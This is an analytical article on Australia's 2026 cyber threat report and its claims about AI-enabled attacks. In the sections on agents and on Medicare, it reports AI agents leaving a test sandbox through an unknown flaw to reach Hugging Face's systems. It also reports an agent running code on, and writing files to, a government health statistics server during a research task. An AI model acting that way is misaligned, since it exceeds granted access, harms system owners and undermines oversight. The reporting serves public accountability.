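# Australia's October 2026 warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks

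## The Australian Signals Directorate and its annual threat report

On 27 October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, released its Annual Cyber Threat Report for 2025-26. In the foreword, Defence Minister Richard Marles called artificial intelligence (AI) "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" of the past year. Marles wrote that attackers were using it to find software weaknesses faster and to exploit them "at unprecedented scale, speed and sophistication". *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, attributed those words to the report rather than to Marles.

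### The agency and what it can see

ASD collects foreign signals intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals abroad. It also protects Australian networks and mounts offensive cyber operations, breaking into or disabling the systems of people who attack Australians. Abigail Bradshaw, the director-general, set out these duties in the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), addressed to Marles as the responsible minister. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General oversee the work, as does the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog for the spy agencies.

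The public mostly deals with ASD through the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), the part of the agency that leads national cyber security. The ACSC runs a 24-hour telephone hotline, publishes alerts and technical advice, and helps organisations hit by cyberattacks. The Defence Intelligence Organisation jointly leads the ACSC's threat assessment team, and ASIO, the domestic security service, contributes intelligence and investigations.

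The Australian Signals Directorate learns about attacks on Australia from several sources. Secret intelligence and foreign partners can reveal an intrusion before the victim knows of it. According to the agency's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025), 37% of the incidents in one of the more serious grades came to light because the ACSC contacted the organisation first. The ACSC also scans internet-facing systems from the outside, so it can often identify who is running a faulty product. Organisations that ask for help provide technical evidence from their networks, and businesses and members of the public report suspected crimes through the government website ReportCyber.

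The ACSC cannot see much of what happens inside private networks unless the owners report it, and the agency assesses that the vast majority of cybercrime goes unreported. Government bodies also underreport. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* cites another of the agency's publications, which found that only 35% of federal entities reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024-25, up from 32% the year before.

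Parliament and the government have tried to improve the flow of information to the ACSC. A November 2024 law stops regulators from using what an organisation voluntarily tells the ACSC about an incident. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with a turnover of $3 million or more and operators of critical infrastructure have been covered by a mandatory reporting scheme for ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data for payment. Even so, the agency cautioned in the notes to its 2024-25 report that its data "will not reflect all cyber threats and trends". The notes do not describe any measure of whether an attacker used AI.

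### Why ASD publishes a report, and who writes it

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is a signals intelligence agency that relies on secrecy, but it publishes a threat report every year because banks, hospitals, power companies and small firms run most of the networks that foreign spies and criminals attack. The ACSC depends on these organisations to fix their systems and report what they see. The stated purpose of ASD's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* is to raise public and industry awareness of emerging threats.

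Martin (2026), in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, wrote that ASD declassifies intelligence to warn likely victims and asks them to report information in return. Bradshaw listed declassification among the agency's efforts to be more open about its activities.

So the document is partly statistics and partly a campaign. ASD wants people to update their software, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, and the minister has a programme to defend. Marles used the previous foreword to promote REDSPICE, a government investment that doubles ASD's size. These motives are a reason to ask what data support each finding, but not to dismiss the findings.

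Marles, the deputy prime minister, signs the foreword. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) writes the chapters, which contain the assessments, figures and cases, with contributions from other public bodies such as the federal police and the privacy regulator. AFP reported that the agency used some AI tools to compile the 2025-26 edition. The famous phrase is Marles's. The agency's announcement, *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, describes attackers operating with "greater scale, speed and sophistication", which uses the same three nouns with a milder adjective.

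The report's web page is dated 26 October 2026, and the agency's announcement is dated 27 October, the day news organisations reported it. The report's figures cover the Australian financial year from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, but in his foreword Marles also refers to later events, from "recent weeks".

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker can use. For example, a home router might open its settings page to anyone who types a certain web address, even without the password. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it in an attack, and an exploit is the code or method used, in this case the web address. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. Time to exploit is the interval between the day a vulnerability becomes public and the first known attack that uses it. Anyone who patches within that interval is safe from that flaw.

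The agency's headline totals count other things, and readers easily confuse them. An incident is a cyber security event to which the ACSC responded, such as when a school asks for help after discovering that a stranger has signed in to the principal's email. The attacker doesn't have to have got in, and organisations can also report a suspicious scan of their network or a phishing message, which tries to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

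A notification is a warning from the ACSC, such as a call telling a dental clinic that its remote-access equipment has a known flaw, and does not prove that an attack occurred. In 2024-25, the ACSC confirmed some form of network compromise in just over 12% of the cases where it gave such a warning. Martin reported that the 2025-26 total also combines warnings to single organisations with collective notices sent to many at once.

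People and businesses file cybercrime reports when they believe they have suffered a crime, for example when a shopper pays online for a bicycle that never arrives. ReportCyber automatically passes each report to the police of the relevant state or territory. Cybercrime reports and incidents are in separate datasets, and many crimes never become incidents, so the sum of the two totals would be meaningless.

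One case in the 2024-25 report illustrates most of these terms. In the last quarter of 2024, a manufacturer told the ACSC that attackers had begun, on a limited scale, to exploit a critical vulnerability in one of its edge devices. Edge devices are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect a private network to the internet. The ACSC searched the Australian internet for the product, found hundreds of organisations using it and notified them. One of them, a major infrastructure provider, installed the patch and within the next 48 hours saw attackers try the exploit and fail.

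### How the ACSC grades incidents

The ACSC places every incident on a scale from Category 1 (C1), the most severe, to Category 6 (C6), the least. The grade depends on how far the attack got and on how important the victim is to the country. This is the grid that the agency printed in its 2024-25 report, with the groups of victims slightly shortened:

| Effect of the attack | Members of the public | Small organisations, sole traders | Medium-sized organisations, schools, local government | State government, research bodies, large organisations, supply chains | Federal government, regulated critical infrastructure | National security, systems of national significance |
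|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained disruption of essential systems | C6 | C5 | C4 | C3 | C1 | C1 |
| Extensive compromise | C6 | C5 | C4 | C3 | C2 | C1 |
| Isolated compromise | C6 | C5 | C5 | C3 | C3 | C2 |
| Coordinated low-level attack | C6 | C6 | C5 | C4 | C3 | C3 |
| Low-level attack | C6 | C6 | C5 | C4 | C4 | C3 |
| Unsuccessful low-level attack | C6 | C6 | C6 | C6 | C6 | C6 |

Critical infrastructure means services such as electricity, banking, transport and telecommunications, and systems of national significance are the most important of these.

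A grade is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a particular victim suffered. An attack that takes over every computer in a family home is a C6, but the same attack on a federal department is a C2. A low-level attack on a national security body is a C3, as is an extensive compromise of a university.

The bottom row held 602 of the 1,253 incidents in 2024-25, so nearly half of the incidents the ACSC counted that year were low-level attacks that failed. There were two C2 incidents and no C1 incidents. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports the 2025-26 incidents by the same groups of victims, which suggests that the agency kept the scheme and that readers can compare the two years.

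### AI in the 2024-25 report

ASD released the previous edition, its sixth, on 14 October 2025, and AI was a minor subject in it. Marles's foreword dealt with state-sponsored spying, ransomware, data breaches and sanctions on Russian cybercriminals, and did not mention AI. In the executive summary, the agency wrote that the prevalence of AI "almost certainly enables malicious cyber actors to execute attacks on a larger scale" and faster. Intelligence agencies use such phrases to express degrees of probability, and "almost certainly" is a strong one. The 2025 report therefore already covered scale and speed, two of the three nouns in the 2026 warning. In a later sentence of the summary, ASD urged businesses to take a safe and secure approach when adopting AI themselves.

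The longest passage on the subject, less than half a page in the part about cybercriminals, concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, code, images or video. The agency wrote that criminals were using these models to sort through large amounts of stolen data for passwords and material they could use in extortion. They were also using them to make fake voices, videos, websites, identity records and personalised phishing emails, so they could pass for someone legitimate with little effort.

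In a shorter passage later in the report, the agency wrote that AI was helping attackers deceive people at scale. Another covers denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or online service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. Attackers often send that traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The agency wrote that AI could manage the botnet automatically and let attackers alter their code quickly to escape detection, which was making such attacks easier for less capable people to carry out.

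All of this takes up roughly 250 words in a document of 52 numbered pages. The agency gave no figures for any of it, and none of the report's two case studies and nine highlighted episodes involved an attacker using AI. AI was also not among the priorities the Australian Signals Directorate listed in its announcement that day, which were better logging of network activity, replacing old technology, managing the risk from suppliers, and preparing for quantum computers able to break today's encryption. The closest Marles and Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, came to mentioning AI was a reference to criminals "leveraging new technologies and techniques" in the opening of the Australian Minister for Defence's *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals* (2025).

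The 2024-25 report does not say that attackers use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, which is the central claim of Marles's 2026 foreword. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) discussed vulnerable software at length and noted that publicly reported vulnerabilities had risen by 28% in a year, but it did not connect either to AI. It also described very fast exploitation by APT40, a hacking group that Australia and its partners believe takes its orders from China's Ministry of State Security. The group often exploited a flaw within hours or days of someone publishing a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that an attack on the flaw works. ASD had published its advisory on the group in July 2024. It linked this speed to APT40's preference for attacking internet-facing applications directly rather than tricking people with phishing, and did not mention AI in its explanation.

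## April to October 2026: warnings and incidents before the report

In April 2026, six months after the 2024-25 report, the Australian Signals Directorate publicly linked AI to the discovery of software flaws. It was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic described the model as its most capable and as highly skilled at software engineering and cyber security. It did not release the model to the general public, but gave selected organisations access for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

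### The April notes on frontier models

Two days after the announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised businesses and government bodies on the model's implications. All software contains vulnerabilities, the agency wrote, but finding a serious one used to take rare expertise, deep knowledge of the system and a lot of time, so many lay undiscovered for years. It said each generation of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, was better at reading and manipulating code, which made flaws steadily cheaper and easier to find and exploit. The agency offered no tests of its own and relied on Anthropic, which had reported that Mythos found flaws that decades of human review and millions of automated tests had missed, and that in some cases this work had led to sophisticated exploits.

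ASD told organisations to expect the threat to change quickly as companies released new models. The most immediate change would be more patches, because software makers would find and fix flaws in their products sooner. ASD also warned that the people who rate the severity of each flaw might fall behind, and that attackers can chain several lesser flaws together. It therefore suggested that organisations consider installing every patch, whatever its rating, and adopt a "patch every day mentality".

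ASD took a calm tone, calling the developments "not unexpected" and noting that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had warned in December 2025 that forthcoming frontier models would pose a high cyber security risk. It also pointed out that the models were finding vulnerabilities that already existed, so software would end up safer if its makers used the models before attackers did. ASD said AI-enabled attacks would become more widely available later.

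By 30 April, OpenAI had released another capable model, GPT-5.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute had published the first independent test of Mythos. In the test, Mythos sometimes completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave the test's limits as much attention as its result. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model often got stuck in more complex ones. ASD took this as a sign that ordinary defences still slow down an attacker who uses AI, and that the attacker's expertise still matters.

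ASD also had results from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had used Mythos for defence. Mozilla had reported that Mythos identified 271 vulnerabilities that the company fixed in a single release, about ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted searches had found. None belonged to a new class of flaw. ASD concluded that AI was dangerous mainly because it speeds up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and that it "does not introduce novel tactics or techniques". On this view, an organisation that had neglected its defences faced the same kinds of attack as before but had less time to prepare.

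The two notes differ most on how soon attackers would have these abilities. In the three weeks between them, researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's methods for finding flaws with inexpensive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the later note, ASD wrote that nobody could safely assume that hostile actors would be many months behind the leading models. Running a frontier system might still cost more than most individuals could afford, but that was changing fast. The British testers had seen Mythos keep improving as they gave it more computing power, so ASD expected an attacker's success to depend increasingly on computing power and time.

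ASD reasonably forecast that malicious actors "will deliver cyber threats at greater scale and speed". But finding a flaw in a research setting is only one part of an attack, and ASD did not describe a case in either note of an attacker using such a model against an Australian organisation.

### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June

Less than eight weeks later, on 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint call to action that described the threat as current. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence closely. Six officials signed the statement, two of them American. Stephanie Crowe, the head of the ACSC, signed for Australia. They told boards and executives that cyber risk was no longer a purely technical matter that they could leave to their specialists. The statement is the only item about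 AI in the Australian Signals Directorate's list of corporate news between the threat reports of October 2025 and October 2026.

The officials wrote that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Marles used the same three nouns in his foreword four months later. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had also used his adjective, "unprecedented", when it announced the statement on 23 June. Its announcement, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), referred to the ability of frontier AI to identify and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale". The allied agencies had therefore settled on most of Marles's phrase before the 2025-26 financial year ended. He was probably repeating a shared position rather than summarising the year's Australian figures.

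The officials wrote in the statement that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", which shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They predicted that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally change both attack and defence within months rather than years.

The signatories gave no figures, cases or sources for these claims. They see secret intelligence, and agencies in five countries agreed on the text, so their claim that attackers were already using AI deserves some weight. But readers outside government could not check it, or tell whether the officials had changed tense because of new attacks or because they wanted executives to hurry.

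In Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026), Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio called the statement a wake-up call. He worried most that organisations believed they could "patch their way out of the problem". He said they had failed to keep up with patches before AI and would certainly fail now, so they should treat a breach as inevitable. The officials had asked for faster patching but, like Barlet, they expected breaches, and they told leaders to rehearse for them.

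### AI agents and harnesses

ASD's warnings up to June were about people who use AI to attack. On 24 July the agency published a note about AI agents that break into other people's computers without being asked to (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers with little human direction. The note responded to a test in which OpenAI tried to measure the greatest hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. To get the solution to the test, the models left the environment that OpenAI had set up for them and reached the internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library and platform for AI researchers.

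ASD stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the episode did not reflect ordinary use. But it thought the test offered a glimpse of what AI agents would be able to do. The models had adapted to obstacles, looked for other routes and combined many technical actions into a sophisticated attack.

Even so, the agency encouraged organisations to use agents, which it said could become a "powerful force multiplier" for network defenders. It recommended starting with low-risk tasks, giving each agent as few permissions as possible and having a person approve important actions. Without such limits, an agent with access to a company's systems might behave in unintended or deceptive ways, expose data, or cause failures that spread between systems.

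After Microsoft's June 2026 security update, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote another note, this one about AI model harnesses. A harness is the software around one or more AI models. It divides a job into steps, assigns them to the models, gives the models tools and checks their output. ASD cited results from security benchmarks such as CyberGym, which indicated that a well-built harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that mid-tier models with a good harness could do about as well as the best ones.

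Microsoft's harness, MDASH, directs more than 100 specialised agents that search for flaws, debate whether they are real and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Microsoft reported that MDASH had helped its researchers find vulnerabilities in parts of Windows. The company's June update contained 206 patches, its most on record, though ASD did not say how many came from MDASH. Anthropic, Cisco and the security firm Hadrian had published similar open-source tools, and OpenAI had built a harness around its coding tool, Codex.

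ASD presented this as good news for organisations without access to Mythos, but it is equally good news for attackers without access. ASD acknowledged that a harness that can find and patch vulnerabilities can also find and exploit them, and that lower costs help opportunistic attackers as well as defenders. If so, Anthropic's decision to restrict one model gave defenders less time than it might seem. ASD thought that defenders would keep an advantage only if they adopted the tools at least as quickly as attackers did and could check and repair what the tools found. The agency had consulted five companies about the note. Four of them (Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI) make products that the note describes, so they know the technology well but also want people to use it.

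### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

Marles wrote in the October foreword that "new threats have emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" in recent weeks. Martin noted that Marles did not identify any specific incident. The foreword does not mention the OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on a government Medicare website or the critical flaws that researchers found in the programming language PHP, although both were in the news in the five weeks before the report came out. Marles's words fit the Medicare incident well, and Martin described it straight after quoting them.

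Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It also ran a website where anyone could generate statistics on Medicare use and medicine spending. In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the events in order.

Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was working on a research task about medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that compiles health statistics. It then got into the Medicare statistics site and retrieved both public and non-public data. The ACSC had no part in discovering the breach, and OpenAI had not yet told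 the Australian government about it when ASD wrote about the Hugging Face test five weeks later.

The government learned of the incident twelve weeks after it happened. After the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

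Services Australia staff found the email during a routine inbox check the following afternoon. The agency's security team confirmed on 15 September that the site had a vulnerability. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had itself known about the incident for at least four weeks before writing. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to do so.

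Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in New York on 24 September, Australian time, that an AI agent had "infiltrated an Australian Government website" and accessed public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The site held non-sensitive statistics, and Albanese said investigators did not so far believe the agent had accessed any personal information. They also had no evidence of a broader compromise of the Services Australia network. ASD was helping with a forensic investigation, which would also look for other affected government systems.

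Albanese also objected to how long OpenAI had stayed silent (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and expressed his disappointment to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It also reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems. By 10 October the count had risen again, with *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) referring to a notice from OpenAI about a sixth Australian government site.

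In its first response, OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). The company did not explain what the actions were.

### Was it a hack?

Security researchers soon questioned Albanese's statement that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined archived copies of the website and found that the agent might have gone where the site directed it. The site had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but the site also let any visitor in automatically as a guest, and its code sent people who wanted statistics to the guest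 entrance.

Martin also offered ordinary explanations for other details in Albanese's account. The site's code may have shown the internal file names to every visitor, and the files the agent wrote to the server may have been charts, which the site had long created on request. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter that it was unclear whether the event was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". He could not understand why an AI agent reading a website was getting so much attention when the FBI appeared to have suffered one of the most consequential data breaches in history.

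Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs at that point, so the sceptics were working from old versions of the website. OpenAI's email of 10 September, which Australian journalists obtained later, supports part of their case, because OpenAI wrote that the model had not needed a private account or a password. But OpenAI also wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read some of the site's internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. A test file is different from a chart that a visitor has requested. Services Australia staff had also confirmed a vulnerability. On this evidence, the agent did more than read a public website, and "unauthorised access" is a fair description. The evidence does not show that it defeated strong defences, because the site seems to have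 had weak ones.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found public records showing that in May and June AI agents also probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, an American university's digital library and the website Data USA. It linked these agents to groups that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The lab said the agents used real attack techniques while trying to do routine data retrieval. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that its review would take months. Transluce's findings are stronger evidence than the Medicare case that agents were attacking websites without being instructed to, because they do not depend on how one interprets the Medicare site's guest access.

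The Medicare incident happened eleven days before the end of the year that the October report covers, though the government found out only afterwards. OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task and did not want it to break into anything. The case therefore supports Marles's remark about the unintended actions of AI agents, but not his main claim about malicious actors, because it was not an attack by a criminal or a foreign state.

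### The Australian inquiry

The government set up a task force to investigate the breaches and began a rapid review of whether AI governance and laws could deal with such incidents (The News International, *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack*, 2026). Albanese also said an inquiry into the breach would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026).

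The head of Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said on 27 September that the committee had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Two days later OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force to help prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend the hearing, and SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) that the company would send its chief strategy officer.

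That officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney on 6 October and began with another apology. He said in his opening statement that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" during internal training and evaluation. The company conceded that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

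Pearlman (2026) gave a fuller account of the hearing in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and monitor its models more closely during training. He said it was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He described the Australian breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated", which is closer to the researchers' view of the incident than to the prime minister's. He concluded that a company should inform people early, even with incomplete information, and said that OpenAI would support tighter safety rules, such as mandatory reporting of breaches.

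Anthropic gave evidence on the same day. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites by its own models and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

The breach mattered politically even though the lost data was, by every account, of little value. Medicare is a trusted institution, and Australians were already wary of AI. In an August survey by JWS Research, before the breach became public, 44% of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity. The government was also trying to attract investment from the American companies it was now questioning. Towards the end of the hearing, the opposition MP Andrew Hastie gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers that AI and its makers had something to offer them. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change.

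### The flaws in PHP

Two weeks after the hearing, news reports credited another OpenAI model with helping to find a dangerous flaw before attackers did. On 21 October the project that maintains PHP, a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages, released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), titled after the flaws' nickname, put the share of websites that they might have affected at 70%. The figure does not measure how many sites attackers broke into.

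An attacker could have used either flaw to run code on a web server without an account there. This can give the attacker control of a website and access to whatever its server stores. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

Reports differ on how much credit AI deserves. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date, and Constantin's headline credited AI with both flaws. OpenAI claimed only that Calif, a security firm, had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two, according to *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same article cited experts who emphasised the human judgement and guidance involved.

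GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face test. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the researchers began with a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and used AI to turn it into working exploits in two weeks. The discovery is best described as the work of skilled people using a capable model, and it fits what ASD wrote in April about old flaws that people had failed to find or understand and about the importance of expert users.

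OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did. The company had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, less than a month after the Medicare disclosure, and it also had a programme to promote. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a scheme in which security engineers check AI findings before passing them to the software's maintainers, then help to write and test the patches. Calif is one of the scheme's partners. The scheme addresses a real difficulty, since AI can report flaws faster than a small team can deal with them.

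Fixing the flaws went less smoothly than finding them. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged that the people involved had "stumbled across the finish line". PHP's maintainers issued corrected releases for four versions of the language, 8.2 to 8.5, which website operators then had to install. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely and warned that its wikis might also suffer outages. CISA, the main American civilian cyber security agency, urged organisations to list all their systems that used PHP and patch them immediately, starting with those exposed to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026).

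## 27 October 2026: what the report said about AI

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) released its threat report six days after the PHP patches. Marles began his foreword by writing that the world still faced its most challenging strategic circumstances since the Second World War, and that the "rules-based international order" was in transition. According to a passage that Martin quoted, cyber operations let adversaries pursue their aims "below the threshold of conventional conflict", which means one country can steal from another or disrupt its services without starting a war.

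The Australian Signals Directorate put AI first among the three "key actions" on the web page where it published the report, although AI came later in the foreword. The agency told organisations to "embrace AI to improve resilience" while preparing for adversaries to use it against them. The other two actions were familiar advice to adopt basic protections, such as a second check at sign-in, and to report suspicious activity. AI had not been among the agency's listed priorities a year earlier.

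The minister and the agency made six main claims about AI between them, in these words:

| Claim | Who made it | Key words | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find vulnerabilities faster | Marles, in the foreword | "find vulnerabilities faster" | Xinhua |
| They exploit them on a greater scale | Marles, in the foreword | "unprecedented scale, speed and sophistication" | Xinhua |
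| Defenders have far less time to patch | ASD, in the report | "days, sometimes only hours" | Martin |
| Scams and phishing work better | ASD, in its announcement | "more efficient, effective and convincing" | Australian Signals Directorate |
| AI agents and model tests are a new source of danger | Marles, in the foreword | "new threats have emerged" | Martin |
| AI has brought no new threats | ASD, in the report | "not introduced new cyber threats" | Martin |

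### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Marles put the first two claims into one sentence, but finding a flaw and exploiting it are different stages of an attack. Finding a flaw harms nobody if the researcher reports it, and criminals can do great damage with flaws that others found years ago.

By October, Mozilla's work with Mythos and Calif's work on PHP had provided good evidence that AI could find flaws. ASD also had some knowledge of its own, so it did not have to rely on AI companies' claims about what their models could do. Australian authorities had been constantly testing new frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, with their Five Eyes partners, according to The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* (2026), an article by the Australian news agency AAP.

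But Mozilla, Calif and the Five Eyes testers are all defenders or researchers, and Marles was writing about malicious actors. Testing a model cannot show what criminals and spies have done with it. To show that, someone would have to catch attackers using AI or trace a flaw they exploited back to an AI search. Marles's sentence contains no such example, and neither do the press accounts of the agency's chapters.

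The dates also complicate Marles's claim that AI was the defining force "over the past year". The report covers the year from July 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos, for a restricted group of users, only twelve weeks before that year ended. Attackers could use earlier models throughout the year, but Mythos, which prompted ASD's first warning about AI and software flaws, cannot explain much of what happened in it. The Queenslander reported that the full impact of attacks using frontier models would probably appear in the report's next edition. Marles's claim is easier to defend if he meant the twelve months to October, but the report's figures end in June.

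Bradshaw, the head of ASD, said AI models were creating "enormous opportunities" but also let attackers identify vulnerabilities and strike "faster, at greater scale, and with greater precision than before". She expected the shift to accelerate.

Her "precision" is a narrower claim than Marles's "sophistication". A precise attack reaches its intended target, as when a false invoice names the right supplier and amount. "Sophistication" suggests advanced methods, but AAP reported that the methods had largely stayed the same and that attackers still relied heavily on collecting usernames and passwords and signing in with them. AI had mainly helped attackers gather information and turn it into an attack more quickly, especially when attacking vulnerable software.

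The word "sophistication" can still be accurate in a limited sense. An attacker might combine several ordinary techniques more skilfully than before, or a beginner might manage an attack that once took an expert. ASD had described both possibilities in its notes earlier in the year. Neither would mean that the most skilled attackers were doing things nobody had done before.

AAP also reported that ASD considered legacy technology, meaning products their makers no longer support, to be Australia's biggest cyber security weakness. This is compatible with calling AI the defining force, because Marles was describing what had changed among attackers, while the agency was describing where Australian networks were easiest to attack. Someone who read only the foreword could still set the wrong priority, because an organisation can replace an old server but can do nothing about a criminal's access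 to AI.

### Where "unprecedented" occurs

In the foreword, "unprecedented" describes the scale, speed and sophistication with which attackers exploit vulnerabilities, not AI or the threat as a whole. AFP's article in The Straits Times opened by saying the agency had called the threat itself "unprecedented", but quoted only that word there. The only full sentence AFP quoted that contains the word is Marles's.

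The word "unprecedented" does not appear in the agency's announcement, in the remarks by Bradshaw that AAP quoted, or in the sentences that Martin quoted from the body of the report. AFP therefore probably took it from the foreword, and no quotation from the agency's own chapters uses it to describe the threat.

The agency may nevertheless have made an equally strong claim about scale. According to AFP, ASD wrote that recent months had shown AI helping criminals and state-sponsored hackers to launch attacks at "greater scale than ever before", which means the scale was unprecedented. But AFP also credited Marles's sentences to the report, so this phrase could have come from the foreword too. It does not mention speed or sophistication.

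An unprecedented scale of exploitation does not necessarily mean an unprecedented threat. The threat depends on how much harm attackers are likely to do, and therefore on how well people defend themselves. Attackers could try more exploits than ever and still do less damage if enough of their targets had installed the patches.

The word "unprecedented" also doesn't specify how large the change is. If attacks on vulnerable software increase every year, their scale is unprecedented every year, whether they rise by 2% or tenfold. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs a count of such attacks over several years and a way to identify the ones that involved AI. ASD's notes to the previous edition didn't describe a way to identify attacks that involved AI.

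### From months to hours

ASD's most concrete claim is that defenders, who "had months to patch" in the past, now have days or even hours. Martin quoted this claim and noted that ASD provided no data directly linking AI to faster exploitation.

AI could have this effect by helping attackers exploit the errors that patches reveal. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old version of the program with the new one, see which lines have changed and work out what was wrong. They then have to write code that exploits the error and test it until it works reliably. Each of these steps consists of reading or writing code, which ASD said in April that new models were getting better at, so work that once took a week of an expert's time might now take an afternoon.

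The comparison with the past is less well supported. ASD does not say when defenders had months, and some did not have months even before 2025-26. In the agency's earlier accounts of APT40 and of the infrastructure provider, the attackers moved within days at most, and ASD did not attribute either case to AI.

The fastest attackers were already fast, but more attackers may now be able to match them, and for more flaws. That would be a serious change, and it is probably the best way to read the agency's sentence. Showing it would require year-by-year data on how long attackers took to exploit a large number of flaws, and a reason to attribute the fall to AI. Attackers could also have become quicker because they were better organised, or because researchers were publishing more demonstration code.

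### Why a shorter time to exploit matters

A firm can become much less safe without changing anything it does. Suppose a firm installs patches every 30 days, and new flaws become public at random times, each with a patch available the same day. Each flaw then stays unpatched for 0 to 30 days, depending on when in the cycle it appeared. The firm is exposed if an exploit arrives before the next patching day.

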